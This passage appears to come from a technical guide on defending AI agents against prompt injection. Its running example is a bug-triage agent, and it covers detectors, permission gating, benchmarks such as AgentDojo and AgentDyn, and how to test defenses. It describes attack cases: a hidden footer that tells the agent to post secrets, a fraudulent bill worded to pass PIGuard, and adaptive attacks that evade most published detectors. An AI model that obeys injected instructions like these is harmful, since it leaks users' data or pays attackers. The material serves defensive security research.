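Contradictions between sources are so common that if each one disabled `write_file`, the triage agent would often be unable to work. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous.

A narrower rule would hold back only calls that depend on the disputed claim. The agent could still read files and fix an unrelated typo, but it would have to resolve the dispute before changing the compiler setting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) treats telling the user about the discrepancy as the right response when going ahead would mean silently choosing one source. *KC-Bench* (2026), a set of 238 tasks, tests whether agents verify or clarify conflicting information before they act. The agent could settle the compiler dispute better by running the build in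 an isolated environment than by counting sources.

Counting sources works only if they are independent. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three copied the same post, the chance is still 10%. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that agreement among agents is weak evidence when the agents share a model or a way of retrieving information. An attacker can easily manufacture agreement by filing the same false report from several accounts, or by publishing a web page and citing it in a report. Agreement between untrusted sources therefore shouldn't restore a permission that the agent lost because of their labels.

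If any contradiction blocks a change, an attacker can delay an urgent security fix with one false report that it breaks the build. Ignoring untrusted contradictions would prevent this, but it would also discard the honest report about the compiler setting. A reasonable compromise is to let an untrusted report trigger a check with a time limit, after which a maintainer decides. The attacker can still waste some computing time and attention, but can't block the fix.

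### Honest mistakes, ambiguity and attacks

These gates help most when the agent has made an ordinary mistake or the request is ambiguous. The table shows how they apply to the triage agent.

| Situation | Confidence gate | Comparing sources |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer asks for a change to "the README", and there are two | can catch it if repeated runs choose different files | no help |
| Trusted build notes are out of date, and a report contradicts them | likely to miss it if the agent trusts the notes | can catch it |
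| A hidden footer tells the agent to post `.env` | may miss it, because a hijacked model can be confident | likely to miss it, because no other source discusses the request |
| Several accounts recommend the same malicious package | may miss it | likely to miss it, and may add false reassurance |

The right response to a low score depends on its cause. Lin and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, which the user can resolve, from missing knowledge, which the agent may be able to look up. If a request doesn't specify which README to change, for example, it makes sense to ask the maintainer, because a web search won't provide the answer.

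A gate that checks for injected text might help against the two attacks, but a rule that doesn't depend on the model's confidence is more dependable. A score can safely add a restriction, as the risk estimates in AIRGuard do. If a high confidence score could also override a label, an attacker could get past the label just by raising the agent's confidence.

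## Gating tool calls on injection detectors

An injection detector reads text and returns a score for how likely it is to contain instructions meant to hijack an agent. The score usually comes from a separate program, so an attacker can't change it just by making the agent confident. A system could remove permissions when the score is high and restore them when it is low. For example, it could let the triage agent keep `write_file` after reading a stranger's report that looks clean. Restoring permissions is riskier because it relies on the detector missing nothing.

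### Narrowing permissions without deleting the text

Developers often use detectors as filters. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three trained classifiers this way in *AutoDojo*. Their software split each tool result into sentences, scored each one with a classifier, and deleted the flagged sentences before the agent read the rest.

Deletion works badly when the alarm is false. A bug report about a chatbot that ignores its instructions may quote exactly the kind of sentence that a classifier flags, and the triage agent can't do much with the report once that sentence is gone. The software could instead keep the text and restrict what the agent may do after reading it:

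1. A tool returns a report, and the detector scores it before the model reads it.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the software marks the context as suspicious.
3. While the mark is there, the software asks for approval of consequential calls that it would otherwise have allowed, and blocks those that would otherwise have needed approval.
4. The mark stays for as long as the report, or anything derived from it, remains in the context.

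The triage agent already needs approval for `write_file` after reading any stranger's report. A detector alarm would block that tool and make `post_comment` require approval too. The added approval would help with false advice, which the label policy lets through. A detector can also catch an injection in mislabeled text, such as a customer's email that support staff copied into a trusted file.

With this design, a false alarm takes some of a maintainer's time but doesn't destroy the report. But the hostile text still reaches the model, so the restrictions have to hold even if the agent is following the attacker's instructions. A stricter version could send flagged text to a quarantined model.

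### Kinds of detector and their errors

The simplest detectors search for known phrases. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the pattern rules in prompt-shield, an open-source tool by the same author, on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler instructions hidden in other content.

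Trained classifiers are usually small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. They detect reworded attacks better, and their published error rates can be low. Munirathinam cites one, PromptSentinel-X, that had 98.5% accuracy and a 0.5% false-alarm rate on 465 test records. But Munirathinam points out that such tests use text similar to the training data, so they don't show how a classifier will perform on what a new user's agent reads.

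Detectors raise more false alarms on harmless text that contains words also found in attacks. NotInject is a set of 339 harmless queries chosen because they contain such words. When Munirathinam added a detector that recognises reworded versions of known attacks, prompt-shield's false-alarm rate on NotInject rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. Another of the tool's detectors, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, made no errors on documents that Munirathinam had generated to test it, but missed all 30 attacks in a new set of 50 business documents. The pattern rules, the rewording detector and the style detector together caught 22 of the 30 and raised two false alarms on the 20 clean documents. These are small tests by the tool's author, but they show how much a result can depend on the test set.

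A larger language model can also act as the detector, which lets it take the user's request into account. DataFilter reads the request with each tool result and removes the parts of the result it classifies as injected. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text being tested, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user.

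Other detectors examine the internal state of the model that runs the agent. A developer can record the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) before and after it reads a document, then train a small classifier to recognise the change that occurs when the model takes up a new task. Such a check could catch an instruction in unfamiliar wording, because it measures the effect on the model. However, it needs access to the model's internals, and it could also flag a new task the user would not object to. The main studies of attacks tuned to detectors did not include any detector known to work this way, so they provide little evidence of how well these checks would withstand such attacks.

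### What an alarm and a pass are worth

How useful a score is also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1 document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector flags 99% of injected documents and 1% of clean ones. Out of a million documents, the detector flags 99 of the 100 that contain injections. It also flags 9,999 clean documents, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If every alarm stopped the agent, most users would probably switch the detector off. But a pass is very informative, since only one of the roughly 990,000 documents that pass contains an injection.

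Now suppose an attacker targets one user, so that 1 in 10 of the documents the user's agent reads contains an injection, and the attacker evades the detector 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 documents, 100 contain injections, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 clean documents, 891 pass. A document that passes therefore has a 90/981 chance of containing an injection, or about 9%, compared with 10% before the scan.

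In general, let π be the share of documents that contain an injection, m the share of those that the detector misses, and f the false-alarm rate. Then

P(injected | passed) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

A pass multiplies the odds of an injection by m/(1 − f), and an alarm multiplies them by (1 − m)/f. A pass cuts the odds to about 1% of their previous value for the ordinary user, but only to 91% for the targeted user. An alarm multiplies the odds by 99 for the ordinary user and still by 10 for the targeted user, for whom about half of all alarms are real. Evasion makes a pass almost uninformative long before it does the same to an alarm, which is a good reason to let detector scores narrow permissions more readily than they widen them.

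The developer can measure f on ordinary documents, but m depends on the attacker. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks estimates m only for attackers who don't adapt.

### Attacks tuned to the detector

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

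Six of the 12 are designed to detect injections. The table shows results for five of these, used with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. PIGuard, PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector are trained classifiers, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. The tuned attacks come from an automated search that made up to 800 attempts at each scenario and, for the first four detectors, had access to the score.

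| Detector | Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Fixed attack succeeds (%) | Tuned attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. PromptGuard barely interfered with the agent's work but stopped very few attacks. Some of the lost work might be recoverable, because a detector that only narrowed the agent's permissions would let it read more.

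With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a detector, so a perfect score against it would not show that a detector works. The tuned attacks succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini alone and 49% of the time with PIGuard added. In a separate test of Data Sentinel, the sixth detector, the attacks evaded it every time.

People did better than the automated search. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated every challenge. On 29 combinations of scenario and defence that both the participants and the search attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search had a 69% success rate.

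The results show that a determined attacker can raise m far above what a fixed benchmark suggests. They don't mean that 71% of real attacks would get past PIGuard, because these attackers had unusual advantages. Someone who emails a company's agent may get only a few attempts and never see a detector's score. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because, in most of their scenarios, an injection can't alter a plan that the agent made before reading the injected text.

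### Tasks that leave the decision to a document

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information. It saw only how often each injection succeeded and had six rounds to improve the text for each goal. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, switching from the fixed attack to this one still raised the success rate from 0.0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's classifier, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter.

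Attack success against PIGuard also depended on the model. It reached only 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but 8.2% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a more capable model. When there was no attack, PIGuard reduced the share of tasks DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Ma and colleagues then sorted the tasks by how much the user left to outside text. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard. The middle success rate is calculated from the other two and the overall figure.

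| What the user leaves to outside text | Example | Attack cases | Attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one given here | 127 | 17.3 |
| Details of the action | Pay the bill in this file | 238 | about 31 |
| The action itself | Do everything on my to-do list | 24 | 54.2 |

The 54.2% figure is uncertain because it represents 13 successes in 24 cases drawn from only four user tasks. The pattern also appeared without a detector. In a second set of benchmarks, it held for coding and shopping tasks but not for everyday-assistant tasks, where the agent followed much the same procedure regardless of what the user had left open.

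One reason to expect this pattern is that an attack can be worded like legitimate content. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a banking agent to pay the bill in a file. PIGuard removed most of the fixed attack because it read like an instruction to an AI assistant. The tuned attack read like part of a bill, with a fee, a due date and an account to pay. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker. A genuine bill also names an account and asks for money, so the wording may not distinguish them. They differ in whether the user owes money to the account's owner, which the document alone can't establish. A detector could catch the fraud by comparing the account with a trusted record of suppliers, but it would then be checking a fact about the payment instead of looking for injected instructions.

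When the user asks the agent to follow a to-do list, a detector strict enough to flag the attacker's item may also flag the user's own items. AttriGuard and FIDES have the same difficulty.

Such tasks are rare in the usual tests. Only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks that Ma and colleagues used let outside text determine the action. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces one of the other benchmarks they used, reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it works. A detector may therefore perform much better on average on AgentDojo than it does for someone who routinely tells an agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

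Three systems that restrict actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, held up better, with attack success at or below 11% for every type of task. ROPE, for example, checks whether the value of a sensitive argument came from the user. These systems can also stop legitimate work. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo, but with it, both tested models completed fewer than 7% of the AgentDyn tasks.

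### OpenAI's comparison with detecting a lie

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Its example is an email about company restructuring that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI says filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such fully developed attacks, because recognising one is "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

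OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what a successful deception can achieve. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer limits how much the worker can refund and has other systems flag likely phishing emails.

ChatGPT applies this idea to data theft. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model is trained to refuse them. For attacks that do persuade the model, Safe Url is designed to detect whether a web address would send information from the conversation to a third party. If it would, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Recognising private information in an outgoing request is easier than recognising deception in the text an agent reads.

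The argument is convincing for the fraudulent bill, where the attack is a false statement about whom to pay. It is less convincing for crude attacks, such as the triage report's footer disguised as a system message. A stranger's bug report shouldn't contain a system message, so a detector can flag it without checking whether its claim is true. Limits on impact also have gaps, since a check for outgoing private data doesn't prevent sabotage.

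### Detectors as one layer

Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post from Mozilla.ai, found PIGuard effective at detecting injections in emails and tables from the BIPIA benchmark. Detectors can also slow a more capable attacker. In the scenarios where the automated search eventually succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 attempts without a detector and 46 with PIGuard.

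Each extra attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. Prompt-shield records suspicious text from each source and becomes stricter after repeated near misses. In one test, ten texts that scored just below the threshold led it to block a later text that scored even lower. An attacker could avoid this by using several accounts or by practising on a private copy of the agent.

The agent's model provides another layer, and recent models resist injections much better than earlier ones. The laboratories' own tests give these figures:

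- **GPT-5.6:** TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports from OpenAI's August 2026 system card that injections in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against the Sol version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attempts by a user to override Sol's instructions succeeded about 0.05% of the time.
- **Claude Fable 5:** Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.
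- **Claude Opus 5.5:** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

The tests differ, so these numbers can't be used to rank the companies. Results also vary greatly between settings for a single model. VentureBeat reports from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attacks in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards helped, but an attacker who made 200 attempts would still have succeeded more than half the time.

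Suppose the agent's model follows 3.77% of the injections that reach it. For the targeted user, about 0.35% of the documents that pass the detector, or 1 in 290, would then hijack the agent. Without the detector, 0.38% would, so nearly all of this user's protection comes from the model. For the ordinary user, the rate would be about 1 in 26 million with the detector and 1 in 265,000 without it. Even with both layers, the targeted user's risk is above the 0.1% limit for an action whose potential loss is a thousand times its benefit.

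Multiplying the rates like this assumes that texts which evade the detector are as good at hijacking the model as other texts. Ma and colleagues found a hint that they may be worse. When they showed their attacker PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its overall success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, largely because the text it rewrote to pass the detector was less effective at steering the agent. But combining detectors is not a dependable solution, since Nasr and colleagues stacked several and their attacks still got through.

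### When a low score can restore a permission

A low detector score is most useful when nobody has a particular reason to attack the agent and a mistake is easy to undo. For example, an agent that sorts newsletters into folders will mostly encounter generic attacks, so text that passes the detector poses little risk, and the user can move a misfiled newsletter back. The developer should still use attacks tuned to the detector to measure how many it misses in the kind of text the agent reads.

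A low detector score shouldn't restore the agent's ability to make payments, publish under the project's name or send private data if an attacker can keep revising the text, or if the user has asked the agent to follow an outside document. For these actions, the labels and the user's request should set the limit on what the agent may do, and the detector should only be able to lower it.

Developers have a reasonable case for letting a low detector score replace a routine approval prompt. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A detector that an attacker evades 90% of the time still catches 10%, so it would do almost as well without interrupting anyone. The rates are close mainly because approval prompts are weak, so the comparison supports removing a prompt only where the developer could accept either error rate.

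An attacker could also disrupt the triage agent by filling reports with phrases that score high enough to trigger alarms. Handling each report in a fresh context would keep an alarm from affecting the agent's other work, but a maintainer would still have to deal with the flagged reports.

For the triage agent, a low detector score could let `write_file` run without approval if the change goes to a separate branch, a draft copy of the project that a maintainer reviews before accepting. If the detector misses an injection, the maintainer can still reject the change. This is safe only if no automated system builds or runs the branch before the review, since doing so could execute malicious code.

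## Testing whether a permission scheme works

Before the maintainers let the triage agent change files without approval, they need to know how often an attacker would succeed and how much ordinary work the scheme would block. Published figures are only a rough guide, because they depend on the attacker, tasks, labels and scoring method used in each test.

### A test procedure

A thorough test has six steps:

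1. Write down what the attacker can do.
2. Run legitimate tasks without attacks, with the scheme on and off, and record how many the agent completes.
3. Run the same tasks with attacks. Record whether the attacker's goal was achieved and whether the agent still completed the user's task.
4. Count how often the agent asks a person for approval.
5. Measure the added delay and cost.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with an attacker who knows the scheme and can revise the attack.

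For step 1, Kim and colleagues distinguish between outsiders who can only alter content the agent retrieves, people who can write part of its input, and insiders who can reach its components. Ma and colleagues test one kind of outsider, who can write in at least one place the agent reads, try repeatedly, and use a leading model to draft attempts. This attacker sees only whether each attempt succeeds, and doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running. A stranger filing bug reports is in roughly the same position, but can also learn the defence if the project publishes its agent's configuration.

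Step 3 needs both measurements because an attacker can stop an agent from working without hijacking it. In *AgentDyn*'s tests of GPT-4o with the detector PromptGuard 2, the agent completed 60.0% of tasks without an attack and 20.8% under attack. Whenever the detector found an injection, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed. With no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of tasks without an attack and 55.5% under attack.

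For step 4, Kolluri and colleagues measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. They point out that earlier papers compared protected agents that couldn't ask for approval with unprotected agents that effectively had unlimited approval. A fairer baseline is an unprotected agent that must ask before every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals allowed, that agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks. The share rose to 35.5% with label tracking, 50.1% with FIDES and 59.1% with PRUDENTIA.

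Their other measure, the total number of approvals, covers only the tasks an agent completes, so an agent can lower its total by failing more often. In most failed runs, the agent kept repeating calls that the policy had refused. A real user would see some of those requests before giving up, so a tester should count the requests from failed runs separately.

Researchers often neglect step 5. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that calls to the quarantined model add delay and use more tokens, but don't measure how much. Li and colleagues recorded delay and token counts when testing PACE but did not publish a figure for the overhead. The overhead can be large. AttriGuard's second run roughly tripled the time per task.

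### AgentDojo and its successors

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most of these schemes use. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office suite, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. Each setting has its own data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, which the agent's tools can read and change. Testers can insert attacks at marked places in that data.

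The first version had 27 injection tasks, which are goals for the attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each one with every user task in the same setting produced 629 test cases. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 36 injection tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

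After each run, ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated data, for example to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report three numbers:

- the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack
- the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
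- the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved

If a tester can report only one of these, the second is the best choice, because an agent that obeys the attacker does badly on it, and so does an agent that refuses to work.

Debenedetti and colleagues intended other researchers to add new attacks to their benchmark, including adaptive ones. But according to Ma and colleagues, most defences have been tested only against the fixed attack texts that come with it. *AgentDyn* adds that newer models have probably been trained on the common attack templates. A low attack success rate on a recent model may therefore be due more to that training than to the permission scheme being tested.

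No single benchmark has replaced AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) still uses it as the main environment for comparing 13 models from six providers. Several newer benchmarks extend it or cover what it leaves out:

- **AgentDyn** has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, GitHub and everyday life. Its tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each requires the agent to revise its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in.
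- **AutoDojo** rewrites the attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn to suit the defence under test.
- **WASP** tests browsing agents on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit.
- **DTap** has more than fifty environments modelled on products such as Google Workspace, PayPal and Slack, and includes an automated attacker.

AgentDyn also puts attacks in more plausible places. One AgentDojo attack appears in the main text of a website owned by Dora, a harmless character with no reason to sabotage it. AgentDyn puts the equivalent attack in an advertising banner, which an outsider could buy.

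AgentDyn is the closest match for the triage agent because it includes GitHub tasks, but its published results are a poor guide to approval-based schemes. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so the researchers instructed them to finish every task without asking. To test a scheme that refers risky calls to a person, the maintainers would need to remove that instruction and simulate the person's answers, including some mistaken approvals.

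### Labels taken from the benchmark's attacks

AgentDojo has no integrity labels, so anyone testing a label-based scheme has to add them. Costa and colleagues took their labels from the benchmark's own attacks, so every attack was labeled correctly. No attack succeeded against FIDES, but this is evidence only about how well it enforces labels that are already correct.

Such labels can mark data as trusted even when an outsider controls it, as one banking task shows. The user asked the agent to change the account password if there was a suspicious transaction. Transaction amounts and dates were labeled trusted, and descriptions untrusted. The agent noticed a large amount, judged it suspicious, and changed the password without reading the hidden description. As Costa and colleagues note, this broke no policy. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so at a real bank an outsider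 might trigger a password change by making a large payment.

A better test would have different people label the fields and attack them. The labeler wouldn't have seen the attacks, and the attacker would then try attacks in every field that an outsider can influence. The tester could report how many of those fields were labeled trusted, as well as how many attacks succeeded.

Labels may also help explain why the same scheme can perform differently in two studies. Kolluri and colleagues found that no attack on WASP succeeded against PRUDENTIA, and they report similar results for FIDES. They labelled all posts and issue descriptions as untrusted, and required a trusted context for every click and keystroke. When Li and colleagues adapted FIDES to WASP themselves and ran it with other models, attacks that used malicious links succeeded in 23.8% to 40.5% of cases. They don't explain why, but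 different labels or policies are one possibility. A developer who installs FIDES would also have to choose labels and policies.

### Errors in the scoring

AgentDojo's automatic scorer can score attacks incorrectly. It counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks on, and 14 against a stricter version in which nothing could read the variables. Costa and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and reduced both counts to zero. Some were plain errors, such as a Slack test that checks whether the agent called the tool that invites a new user. The test counted an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked the call.

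Other cases depended on judgement. One attack created a calendar event with no participants, which the policy allowed because the event revealed nothing to anyone. The attacker achieved their goal, but Costa and colleagues did not count it as an injection their policies were meant to stop. Excluding it is reasonable if the reader knows the policy. A tester should publish both the raw count and the reviewed count, with the reason for every change.

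The scorer can also overstate how much useful work an agent does. The stricter version of FIDES sometimes passed tasks that required reading text it could not see. In one, the user asked how much a New Year's gift had cost, and the agent guessed correctly because only one payment was dated 1 January. In another, the user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month". The agent had no details of the bill, so the correct response was to do nothing.

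### Agents that are safe because they fail

An agent that does nothing scores perfectly on security. CaMeL came close to doing nothing on *AgentDyn*, where no attack succeeded but the agent completed no tasks with any of four models. CaMeL fixes its program before it reads any results, but every AgentDyn task requires a change of plan. Its results elsewhere are much better, so the zeros reflect a poor match between its design and these tasks. Testing each scheme alongside an agent that never calls a tool would show how much of the scheme's score comes from inaction.

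Attacks can also fail because the model is weak. On *AgentDyn* with no defence, attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time against both Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude completed 60% of the legitimate tasks and Llama only 10%. Some attacks on Llama may have failed because it couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. A fair test therefore compares the same model with and without the scheme.

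### How much zero successes can prove

Li and colleagues tested PACE against an adaptive attacker on 30 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. The attacking program received the agent's tool calls, the gate's decisions and, for each call that failed, the first check it didn't pass. It proposed four new texts per round and had up to 50 runs for each pair. It succeeded on 21 of the 30 pairs when the agent was unprotected and on none when the agent used PACE.

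The unprotected run is an important control, since a failed attack is weak evidence for a defence if it would have failed anyway. The zero is harder to interpret. If the true success rate is r, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the data are compatible with any rate for which this chance is at least 5%, so

r ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 30, the limit is about 9.5%. Li and colleagues give 11.4% because they use a different, two-sided interval. The table shows the limit for larger tests in which every attempt fails.

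| Independent attempts | Highest compatible success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 2,995 | 0.1 |

An action whose potential loss is a thousand times its benefit needs a limit of roughly 0.1%. Supporting that limit would take about a hundred times as many attempts as the PACE test used.

PACE faced 1,500 runs, 50 on each of 30 pairs, but runs on the same pair are too similar to count as independent. The agent proposed the attacker's exact call in only 14 pairs, so the gate never had to refuse that call in the other 16. The gate blocked all 157 of the calls that were proposed. Based on the 14 pairs, the upper limit on the gate's failure rate would be about 19%.

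The adaptive test also drew all 30 of its pairs from the 375 of AgentDojo's 629 in which the attacker's goal went beyond what the user's request authorised. In the other 254, which included 84 of the 144 banking pairs, the attacker's calls passed PACE's authorisation check, though another check might still have blocked them. The adaptive test left out banking altogether. The zero is therefore evidence about the attacks PACE is best equipped to stop, and an attacker would look for the others.

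Running one fixed injection 2,995 times wouldn't establish the 0.1% limit either. The attempts have to vary as real attacks do, including in their wording, their goal, where the text appears and what the user asked for. Even then, the limit applies to a single attempt. If each hostile bug report had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 9.5% for a hundred reports and 63% for a thousand.

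### Comparing what can go wrong

The attack success rates of different schemes come from different tests, so ranking them would be misleading. The table instead compares what each kind of scheme has to get right, what assurance it can offer, and how a failure would become visible.

| Scheme | What has to be right | Kind of assurance | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the whole context, with fixed rules | the label on every source and the policy for every tool | a guarantee that checked calls obey the policy, if the labels are right | a mislabelled source lets an attack through with no alarm, while label creep visibly blocks ordinary work |
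| Labels removed by estimating influence | attribution, meaning which inputs affected a call, as well as the labels and policy | an error rate for calls like those in the test | a hijacked call runs with a trusted label |
| Capabilities for each task | the grant made from the request and the description of each tool's effects | a guarantee that calls stay within the grant | an attack succeeds inside a broad grant, or the agent gets stuck with a narrow one |
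| Isolation of untrusted text | the labels, the policy and what may return to the planner | a guarantee that hidden text can't add steps to the plan, apart from permitted answers | a false summary or a wrong argument appears in a normal-looking call |
| Confidence gates | calibration for this model and these tasks | an error rate for similar tasks | the agent makes a wrong call with high confidence |
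| Injection detectors | the miss rate against attackers who adapt | an error rate for similar attacks | a missed attack raises no alarm, while a false alarm interrupts work |
| Human approval | the information in the prompt and the person's attention | none beyond the person's judgement | the log shows an approved call |

Inspection and proof are better than sampling for checking most of the guarantees. If a policy forbids `write_file` in an untrusted context, a programmer can inspect the code that enforces the rule, or prove that it does so for every input. Attack tests are more useful for finding mistakes that a proof assumes are absent, such as a wrong label, a tool with an undocumented effect or a route around the gate. Testing is the only way to check estimates and detectors.

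Users notice and complain when a scheme blocks ordinary work, but an attack that gets through may leave only a permitted call in the log. Developers will therefore hear far more about excessive strictness than about missed attacks, and may loosen the scheme without learning whether more attacks succeed. One way to find out is to plant harmless test injections among real inputs. For example, the maintainers could file reports telling the triage agent to make a recognisable but harmless change in a test copy of the project, then count how often it does so.

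### Evidence from real use

Public incidents show the threat is real. Kim and colleagues list cases in which prompt injection exposed private GitHub repositories, and others in which attackers stole data through malicious documents and forwarded emails or used web agents to reach people's bank accounts. Some well-known cases, such as Noma Labs' attack on a GitHub agent, are researchers' demonstrations. But a list of incidents can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many agents were running.

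The main evidence for FIDES (Costa and colleagues), PRUDENTIA (Kolluri and colleagues) and PACE (Li and colleagues) comes from simulated tasks. None of the three teams reports how often its gates stop a call in everyday use, or how many of the stopped calls are attacks. The closest usage figure is Anthropic's approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, but those prompts don't depend on integrity labels.

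A project can collect some of this evidence itself. With Microsoft's dry-run mode, the maintainers could record for a month which calls the policy would have blocked, then check whether each one was an attack. If the policy would have blocked 200 of 10,000 calls and two of those were attacks, enforcing it would have meant lost work or extra approvals for the other 198.

The record of blocked calls leaves out the attacks that the policy missed. The maintainers would have to examine a random sample of allowed calls to estimate how many attacks got through. If the triage agent made ten consequential calls a day, collecting the 2,995 needed to support the 0.1% limit would take about ten months.
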